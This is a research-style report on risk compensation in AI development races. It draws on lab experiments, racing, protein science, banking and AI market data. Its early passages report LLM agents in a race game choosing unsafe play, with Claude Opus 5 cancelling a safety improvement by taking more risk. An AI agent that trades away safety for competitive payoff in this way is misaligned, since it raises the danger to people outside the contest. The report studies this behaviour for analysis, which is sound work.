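| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum | Offset when the maximum falls from 90% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −25% |
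| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 26% |

Each model's figure comes from only ten races, so the offsets are rough, and GPT-5.4-nano's negative offset may well be due to chance. But all three Gemini models played Unsafe more often as it became less dangerous, which cancelled part of the improvement.

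Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, playing Unsafe almost all the time at the 10% maximum and almost never at 90%. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 10% would therefore raise the winner's setback risk from about zero to nearly 10%, more than offsetting the safety improvement. This is not necessarily a mistake, because two players who are always unsafe earn slightly more at the 10% maximum than two who are always safe, as the earnings table shows. An agent that follows its payoffs closely can be very careful when danger is high and still undo a safety improvement, much as the lab in Trammell's model does.

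People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues grouped races with similar sequences of choices and positions and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Even a model with a similar average to people's could behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe nearly as often as people did, but the rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices and one of the weakest predictors of the model's.

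Instructions affected AI agents' choices much more than any personal trait affected people's. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relationship with Unsafe play. When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, the AI agents' Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the wording of their instructions could matter more than how the prize is divided.

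An agent may also choose without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, so they may have understood the game better.

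### Races with three to five agents

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of the two small OpenAI models. Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of players rose. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time.

These figures do not isolate the effect of competition, because the payments also change with the number of players. In each round, all the players divide the same total income, however many there are, and safe players pay a cost of 1. If everyone plays Safe, each earns 1 per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. The prompts were also longer in the larger races, and there was no matching two-player race.

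The effect of position depended on the instructions. When they did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When they described the executive as risk-seeking, the pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurs because copies that often play Unsafe move ahead and then keep playing it often, so being ahead may not be the cause.

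### What students and small prizes can show about firms

These experiments are better evidence of whether a mechanism exists than of how strong it would be among AI companies. Purdue students earned an average of $24.50 for about 90 minutes. In the AI race experiment, the prize was worth £2, and a setback could only cancel money the participant had just won. An AI developer that causes a disaster could lose its existing business, and other people could die.

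Larger prizes alone might not change much, because in the models above a risk-neutral competitor makes the same choices if every payoff grows by the same factor. The main thing laboratory experiments lack is a large stake. An experimenter could create one by paying participants well for an earlier task and then putting those earnings at risk. When prizes are small, boredom, curiosity and the pleasure of winning also affect choices more than they would in a decision worth billions.

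Firms have specialists and time to think, so they should make fewer simple mistakes than students, such as betting when they should not. But the students could practise, and in the Copenhagen experiment people gambled less with experience, whereas a developer may get no second attempt after a catastrophe. The people who run AI companies are also not a random sample. If they resemble the participants who worked hardest, they may gamble more than the average student.

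### Changing the prize and the technology together

None of these experiments varies both the prize split and the safety technology, so none can test whether a more concentrated prize reduces the offset.

A balloon task would suit such a test. *Winner Takes It All* (2025), an experimental design from ETH Zurich, varies the number of prizes and measures willingness to take risks with a virtual balloon that pays more as it grows but becomes more likely to burst. The task could be adapted so that two players each inflate a balloon without seeing the other's. A larger balloon would improve a player's chance of winning, but if either balloon burst, both players would lose everything. A maximum size would represent the performance ceiling, and tougher rubber would represent the safety technology.

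The basic experiment needs four groups, one for each combination of prize split (100 to 0 or 75 to 25) and balloon (ordinary or tougher). If switching to tougher balloons corresponds to raising safety quality from 2 to 4 in the two-developer game described earlier, with the ratio form, the risk should fall by 24 percentage points under the 100 to 0 split and stay the same under the 75 to 25 split.

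Researchers should compare the risks implied by the sizes players choose, because counting actual bursts would add chance to the results. Two more groups could play for the whole prize, with enough extra luck to make the contest equivalent in the game to the 75 to 25 split. If real players respond differently to the two, the division of the prize matters in itself, as the extra effort in the Purdue lottery suggests it might. Another version without the size limit would test how the limit affects players' choices.

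Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the chosen risk varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference in risk between the two prizes. They would need about 35 pairs per group if people responded as strongly as the game predicts, and about 550 per group if people responded a quarter as strongly. The weaker response is quite possible. In the Copenhagen experiment, theory predicted that effort would differ by 24 between the winner-take-all prize and the most equal split, but the actual difference was less than 4.

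## Field evidence from other contests

Racing drivers risk injury, scientists risk years of work and banks risk closure, while laboratory participants risk a few dollars, so field contests are better evidence of how people behave when they have a lot to lose. But researchers can seldom assign the prizes or safety equipment in these contests, and when either changes, other things usually change too.

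### Safer cars on ordinary roads

Ordinary driving is a useful baseline because it has hardly any prize. A driver who takes a risk gets home a little earlier but doesn't beat a rival. After American states and then the federal government began to require seat belts and other protection in cars, the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant compared this estimate with the actual death rate and found no benefit. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that protected drivers had become more reckless, and that extra deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists had offset about 100% of the lives saved inside cars.

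The result depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 50,000 deaths without the rules, the equipment should prevent 10% of them, and 50,000 people actually die. The offset is then 100%. But if the forecast was about 5% too low, and 52,500 people would have died without the rules, the equipment should have lowered deaths to 47,250, and the offset is only 52%.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* concludes that safety standards reduced deaths, and that the evidence does not support Peltzman's theory that better-protected drivers hurry to have more time to earn money. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat belt use across American states over time and found that belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that wearers drove more carelessly.

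Some studies of individual drivers and accidents support Peltzman. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used individual accident reports and concluded that both aggressive and inattentive driving probably increase as driving becomes safer. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. But safety-conscious people were more likely to have this equipment, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Finding no significant benefit is also weaker evidence than measuring a change in driving, because the data may be too noisy to reveal a small benefit.

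Other studies may have been too short. Trammell points out in *Notes on risk compensation* that drivers need time to notice that their cars have become safer and to change their habits. In a reverse example from Sweden, insurance claims fell by 40% when the country switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, according to *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Claims returned to normal after six weeks, and deaths returned to their earlier level after two years. Presumably people drove carefully until the new arrangement stopped feeling dangerous.

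### Safer cars on racetracks

In NASCAR, the main American stock car racing series, drivers earn prize money and championship points according to their finishing position. Even drivers well behind the winner get some of both, so the prize is shared and drivers have a reason to compete for almost every place. The sport is also easier to study than ordinary traffic. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel explains that he could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

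Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If accidents rise in the same proportion, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset of 18%. Five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty, also had more accidents as their cars became safer, so an influx of reckless newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But anything else that changed steadily over the period, such as how evenly matched the teams were, could have caused some of the extra accidents.

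A sudden rule change makes it easier to rule out slow trends. In 2001 NASCAR's biggest star, Dale Earnhardt, died in a crash at the Daytona 500, and later that year NASCAR made drivers wear the HANS device, which stops the head from whipping forward in a crash. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that the requirement led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. But other things changed around the same time. According to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*, tracks began to replace concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002. Earnhardt's death may also have made drivers more careful for a time, which would hide part of their response to the device.

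The changes clearly helped the drivers themselves. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reports that accidents became more frequent in the five years after Earnhardt's death, but injuries fell and none of about 3,000 crashes killed anyone.

Formula One drivers seem to have offset much more of their safety gains. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is a full offset. Formula One then gave championship points only to the first six finishers, whereas NASCAR rewarded far more of the field. The larger offset therefore occurred in the sport with the more concentrated prize, the opposite of what the two-developer game and Gan's simulation predict. But the two sports also differed in their cars, tracks and dangers, so this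 comparison is weak evidence about the prize's effect.

### The prize or the room to go faster

Racing offers better data than ordinary driving, but these estimates don't show that people offset more when they compete. Estimates from ordinary roads range from no offset to full offset, and the racing estimates, about 18% and 100%, fall within that range.

Trammell attributes the strong compensation in racing to drivers being far from their performance ceiling. This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of the prize, because the prize makes going faster worthwhile. The NASCAR results do imply that danger had been holding drivers back, since a driver who was already taking every useful risk could not have become more reckless in a safer car.

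In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* (1992), Brian Becker and Mark Huselid studied the effect of prizes directly, using data from professional car racing. They found that a larger gap between the rewards for high and low finishers improved drivers' performance but made them drive less safely. Both effects levelled off when the gap was already large. Drivers may have been running out of useful risks to take, and the extra money may also have mattered less to them by then. The study measures how prizes affect the level of risk, but not how they change drivers' response to safer cars.

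A better test would use the requirement to wear the HANS head and neck restraint, which applied to races with different purses. If a concentrated prize pushes drivers towards their limit, they should have responded less to the device in the races with the most unequal purses. If it instead makes them quicker to exploit new protection, they should have responded more.

Researchers would have to define the ceiling carefully. NASCAR has long restricted engine power at its fastest tracks, so drivers can keep the accelerator down for most of a lap. They can still take more risk by fighting for position in a tight pack. Similarly, a limit on computing power might cap how large an AI system developers can train but still let them save time by cutting back on testing.

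### Scientists racing to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied about 20,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. A poor structure endangers nobody directly, but quality plays much the same role as safety in the AI race models, because it takes time and a team that spends that time may lose first place.

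In Hill and Stein's model, each scientist chooses how long to work without knowing how far a rival has progressed. A more important protein raises the rewards for first and second place in the same proportion, so importance alone gives scientists no reason to hurry. They hurry more on important proteins only because those proteins attract more rivals.

To measure importance, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it. They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking with proteins near the bottom:

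| | Less important proteins | More important proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race between teams | about 6% | about 10% |
| Time from collecting the data to submitting the structure | about 22 months | about 19 months |
| Quality | – | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Quality might be lower for important proteins because they are harder to solve. Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each protein, which reduced the estimated quality gap by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded consortia whose task is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care much less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more important, but less steeply. From the difference between the consortia and other researchers, Hill and Stein attribute to competition a quality loss of 0.4 standard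 deviations and a time saving of more than four months. The true quality loss could be larger, since the consortia may feel some competition too.

In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project of their own, and randomly told some that a rival was very probably working on the same thing and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on that measure. The real difference in quality checks could be larger, because people may be reluctant to admit that they would cut corners. Scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would work faster if they had a rival.

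Later teams solved the same protein structures again and closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But an improved structure took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the repeated work has cost an estimated $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

Structural biology once had a custom that relieved the pressure to rush without dividing the prize. To determine a protein's shape, a team must first grow a crystal of it, which takes a good deal of luck, and then patiently build an accurate model from X-ray data. In the early decades, once a team announced that it had a crystal, others usually left it alone to finish. One team could still get all the credit, but the race ended before the careful modelling began. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

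### What second place is worth

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how unequal the prize was in 1,611 races in which each team had submitted its structure to the archive before the other's became public. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, so the two shared the citations 56 to 44. This prize spread of 0.12 is far from the winner-take-all prize that many models of scientific races assume.

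The division depends on how late the second team is. When two papers on a structure came out within a month of each other, they received equal numbers of citations, but a team about eight months behind received half as many as the winner. Slow teams may differ from fast ones in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Reputation also matters. A well-known team that beat a little-known one got 65% of their combined citations, but a little-known team that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

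Scientists expect second place to be worth much less. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, then compared the answers with what happened in the archive:

| | Scientists expect | All projects | Projects most like the survey's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
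| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The model in *Race to the Bottom* can show how much this pessimism matters. Suppose a team knows that it has a rival, which may have started up to a year earlier or later. If both plan to work for the same time, finishing a month sooner raises the team's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. How much its expected reward rises then depends on the split:

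- by 8.3% if the winner takes everything;
- by 3.5% under the 71 to 29 split that scientists expect;
- by 1.0% under the actual split of 56 to 44.

Scientists who act on their beliefs about how citations are split therefore have about three and a half times as much reason to hurry as the actual split justifies. Telling them the actual split might slow them down as much as changing the prize would.

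Their pessimism may be partly right, however, because the prize includes more than citations to one paper. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work. The pessimists may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlap with their own in ways not recorded in the archive.

AI developers also have to act on the prize they expect. If they believe the first company to reach some level of capability will take the whole market, they may race as hard as if that were true, even if customers later split their spending among several companies. Market shares so far are therefore only indirect evidence of how strong the incentive to race is.

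Teams that learned they had lost before finishing their own protein structure, but carried on, did not become reckless. They took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already submitted theirs, added more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and often used the winner's published structure to improve their own. They behaved very differently from the desperate laggard in the models of leaders and followers. They could no longer come first, but a better paper could still earn a reward. Teams that gave up may not appear in the data, however.

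### Banks with more to lose

A bank's licence and customer relationships, known as its franchise, bring in profits for as long as the bank stays open. The franchise is a stake because a bank loses it by failing, but not by losing some business to a competitor. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley tested whether a valuable franchise makes banks careful. American deposit insurance at the time charged safe and risky banks the same rate, so a bank with little to lose had good reason to take risks with its depositors' money.

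Keeley measured a bank's franchise value by comparing its stock market value with the book value of its assets. Banks with more valuable franchises held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought them safer. Keeley argued that growing competition had eroded these franchises and helped cause the many bank failures of the 1980s. But good management could make a bank both valuable and safe, so the pattern does not prove that banks were careful because they had more to lose.

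Evidence on how competition itself affects bank stability is mixed. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) pointed out that banks with little competition charge more for loans, which may push their borrowers into riskier projects. Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of competition on stability was close to zero. This doesn't rule out that a valuable franchise makes a bank more careful, because competition also affects banks in other ways. But the near-zero average is a reason to doubt that having fewer, more profitable AI developers would by itself make them safer.

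### When other people bear the risk

A racing driver who crashes may be hurt and usually loses the race, and a scientist who publishes a poor structure risks their own reputation. An AI developer that causes a disaster may harm everyone, including people who had nothing to gain from the contest.

The HANS device protects only the driver, so a spectator's risk would have stayed the same if nobody had changed their behaviour. For spectators, R₀ and R₁ are therefore equal, the offset is undefined because its formula divides by zero, and any additional crash adds risk with no safety gain to offset it. An AI safety technique could have the same weakness if it prevented mistakes that embarrass a developer or drive away its customers but did nothing to stop criminals from misusing the system. The developer might then release the system more widely and leave outsiders in more danger than before.

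Drivers also take more risk when somebody else pays for accidents. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the United States from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory or reduced drivers' liability for accidents. They found that both insurance and reduced liability increased traffic deaths. An AI developer that would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster resembles a driver whose insurer pays for most of the damage.

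Racing may therefore be a poor guide to both the level of risk in AI and how much of a safety improvement developers would offset by taking more risk. Drivers are cautious because they could be hurt, so they have caution to give up when their cars become safer. Developers that ignore most of the danger, like the competing labs in Gan's simulation, have less caution to give up. By this reasoning, AI developers would take more risk than racing drivers but offset less of a safety improvement.

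Drivers and their teams could also learn how well the new equipment worked from the 3,000 NASCAR crashes in five years. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, so their response to a new safety technique would depend on how much they believed it helped.

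## What the AI market shows about prizes, followers and safety

Racing drivers and structural biologists are only partly comparable to AI developers. By late 2026, AI developers earn enough that their revenues show how much a company keeps when it falls behind, and benchmark scores show how quickly rivals catch up. Neither measures danger, so the evidence on the prize is much better than the evidence on risk compensation.

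### What second place earns

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which draws on the company's securities filing. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to a person familiar with its results in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), also gives OpenAI's second-quarter revenue and its growth over the year, so the two companies can be compared over time:

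| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion | 27% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | about $10 billion | 63% |

OpenAI's share of the pair's combined revenue fell from nearly three quarters to little more than a third, even though its own revenue grew to about 2.6 times its earlier level. The prize spread between the two in the latest quarter is 0.26, far below the value of 1 for a winner-take-all prize.

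The real spread may be smaller still, because the companies count revenue differently. 金融界 explains that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave its annualized revenue as about $50 billion, down from the $70 billion it had told investors a month before. Sources told Axios that month that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If the same ratio of 70 to 50 held for the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method would be about $14 billion, and the spread would be about 0.10.

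Third place has done worse. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, estimates how businesses divide their spending on direct access to models:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Google lost more than half its share in a year when its models were mostly some way behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Gemini was closer to the frontier in October than at any time since February. But Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent 5.4 times as much on AI as in the previous year. If spending on direct access grew at the same rate, Google's income from it more than doubled. So far, developers that fell behind have lost market share, but their sales have not shrunk.

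The prize for Anthropic and OpenAI is the profit that investors expect later, rather than current revenue. Neither company makes an operating profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI had one of $10.9 billion. Investors value the two almost equally. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public and that OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion.

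Near-equal valuations are consistent with either a shared prize or a winner-take-all contest in which the companies have equal chances. Investors' reactions to a rival's breakthrough could distinguish these cases. The news should sharply reduce a company's value if there will be only one winner, but it might have little effect in a growing shared market. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, so there are not yet two share prices to compare.

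Large spending commitments that depend on future success can turn a prize that looks shared into one that is close to winner-take-all for a company's owners. A company that earns $10 billion a quarter in second place seems to have a large stake, which should make it careful, but how much of that stake would survive a real defeat depends on what the company owes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It has $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit, and presumably many years to pay. But if it fell far behind and its revenue shrank, these bills could absorb all of the business's remaining value. With limited liability, its owners would then have little left to protect and good reason to gamble.

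### How soon rivals catch up

The best-measured followers are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each major open-weight model and identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, compares how long a task open-weight and closed models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares their cybersecurity skills.

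| What is compared | Leading open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 93 days |
| General ability, American open-weight models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Several | about 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |

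The delay also depends on the day of measurement and on what counts as a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it has fallen a day further behind every day since. Measured from October 23, when customers could first use it online, the delay was 52 days. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release. If Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27 as planned, K3 was 195 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

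Closed models score closer to one another. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points. By November 11, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 had broken the tie for first place with a new record of 174.

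All these comparisons use released models, so the gap between the companies' private models is probably larger. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower does so for one month, a public gap of 93 days means a private gap of about five months. The public gap is the relevant one for revenue, because customers can't buy a private model, but the private gap is the relevant one for the race to automate AI research, because a company's own researchers can use a model long before anybody else.

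### Customers who leave and customers who buy twice

How much a lead earns depends on how quickly customers respond to it and whether they then stay. Consumers of generative AI respond quickly, but most don't stay. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Depending on the company, 20% to 45% of paying customers were still subscribers a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose around major model releases. Consumers also regarded the services as increasingly close substitutes, and fewer paid for several at once as each service came to do more.

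Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the card records leave out free users and company accounts. They also end in April 2026. Only 2.9% of consumers in the data paid for any of the four services, so the evidence covers a small, young and relatively well-paid part of the public.

Businesses more often buy from both leaders. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses spending data from Ramp, which manages corporate expenses. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, about half of those that paid for AI. These customers can move work from one supplier to the other without cancelling anything. PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes services that send each task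 to whichever model does it best.

With such a service, a single task may have only one winner while the market stays divided, because one developer may be best at coding and another at answering customer complaints. Each developer still has a strong reason to improve. Like A and B in the opening example, rivals can earn nearly equal revenues and compete as hard as they would for the whole prize. The switching around new releases suggests that the real contest is quite decisive, even though its prize spread is small.

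Sources disagree about how easily customers switch models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which many companies have built into the systems that test and release their software. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), using earlier data from Ramp, reports instead that businesses switch models easily as performance, prices and data rules change.

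The chairs of two US House committees, both Republicans, sided with the first view in a report of November 20, 2026, on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, they found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

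If customers do stay for years, being first is worth more than the follower delay suggests. A developer with a three-month lead earns three months of extra income from customers who leave as soon as a rival catches up, but four years of income from customers who build its model into their systems and stay that long. Lock-in protects whichever developer is ahead when customers commit, so it can intensify the race for customers before they commit and weaken it afterwards. A ban of the kind the House chairs propose would also change the prize by taking customers away from followers and leaving more of the market to the American leaders, unless American open models replaced the Chinese ones.

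Followers have a larger share of AI usage than of revenue. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models account for 19% of business usage, up from 11%, but only 4% of spending, which implies that closed models earn more than five times as much per unit of usage. Danger may depend more on usage than on revenue, because each running system can fail or be used by a criminal, so followers may add more to the danger than their small revenue suggests.

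Low prices explain part of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Ramp's average price for a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, fell 21% in a month. In its filing, Anthropic attributes about $600 million of lost revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts. An executive at a company that buys AI called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

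Competition between AI developers leaves much of the value of their products with customers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $124.50, or about $172 billion a year for 115 million users, which is far more than the estimated American revenue from generative AI. The median was only $11.40, so the average depends on a few people who value the tools very highly.

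Price competition makes developers more careful only if it shrinks the winner's extra reward by a larger proportion than it shrinks what the loser keeps. A fast follower's price cuts could shrink either one more, because they end the leader's high margins early but also cut the earnings of every developer that has fallen behind.

### Could one developer still take everything?

The evidence so far comes from contests to sell the next model, but the argument for a winner-take-all prize is about a contest in which AI takes over AI research and a small lead grows instead of shrinking.

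Suppose a leader builds a system that speeds up its research tenfold, and its nearest follower is three months from building the same system. By the time the follower has it, the leader has done 30 months of research at the old pace. The follower is still three months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times what it would have been. If each new system speeds up research again, the gap keeps widening. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think improvements in AI software could well speed up research faster than further improvements become harder to find, even without more chips.

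Such a lead would also change what customers do. Egan and colleagues expect competition to hold prices down because the leading models have converged in ability, but they add that consumers care so much about quality that a provider could gain lasting market power if rivals could not match its quality. Customers now spread across several providers because they can switch easily, but in that case almost all of them would switch to the same one.

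There are some signs of acceleration. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2's record on Epoch AI's index was higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. But when Epoch AI tested six models on eleven realistic tasks from its own research and communications work, it concluded that they could not yet automate that work. The AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's simulation assumes that this kind of automation is coming, but does not show that automation has begun to separate the leaders.

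One objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles its pace. The three-month lead in the example would then equal six months of research at the old pace, instead of 30. The best direct evidence on this limit, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), supports either side, depending on how experiments are modelled. In one version of their analysis, which used data from four AI developers, more research labour could largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In another, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, it could not.

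Chips also limit how much of the market a winner could serve. Three days after presenting Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Even a leader with a much better model leaves some customers to the runner-up if it can't serve them all.

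But the same shortage protects the leaders from companies that have even fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the computing power sold since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. A company can partly overcome this disadvantage by publishing its model's weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which hosts models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Other companies' machines help a follower serve customers but don't help it train its next model, and training is where a race in automated research would take place.

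The other objection is that a technical lead turns into economic power slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the pace depends on how fast people and organisations change, which takes decades. Ramp's data fit that so far. The top 1% of companies spend about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company spends $16, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Stevens finds in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026) that businesses' AI use still falls sharply at weekends, which it would not do if agents worked around the clock without people.

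This seems to contradict Menlo Ventures' finding that agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Both findings can be true, because an agent may do most of the work during the day and stop when the person directing it goes home.

Slow adoption is a stronger argument against one company taking over the economy than against one company pulling ahead in research. A developer can use its own research system as soon as training finishes, without waiting for customers to adopt it. If it chose not to sell the system, neither revenue nor public benchmarks would reveal its lead. The market data are therefore evidence against a winner-take-all prize in today's business, but they provide little evidence about a later contest over automated research. Its outcome would depend mainly on how much the leader's research speeds up before the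 follower has a similar system.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers have said in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take at each level of capability, that they may change those precautions in response to rivals' conduct. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

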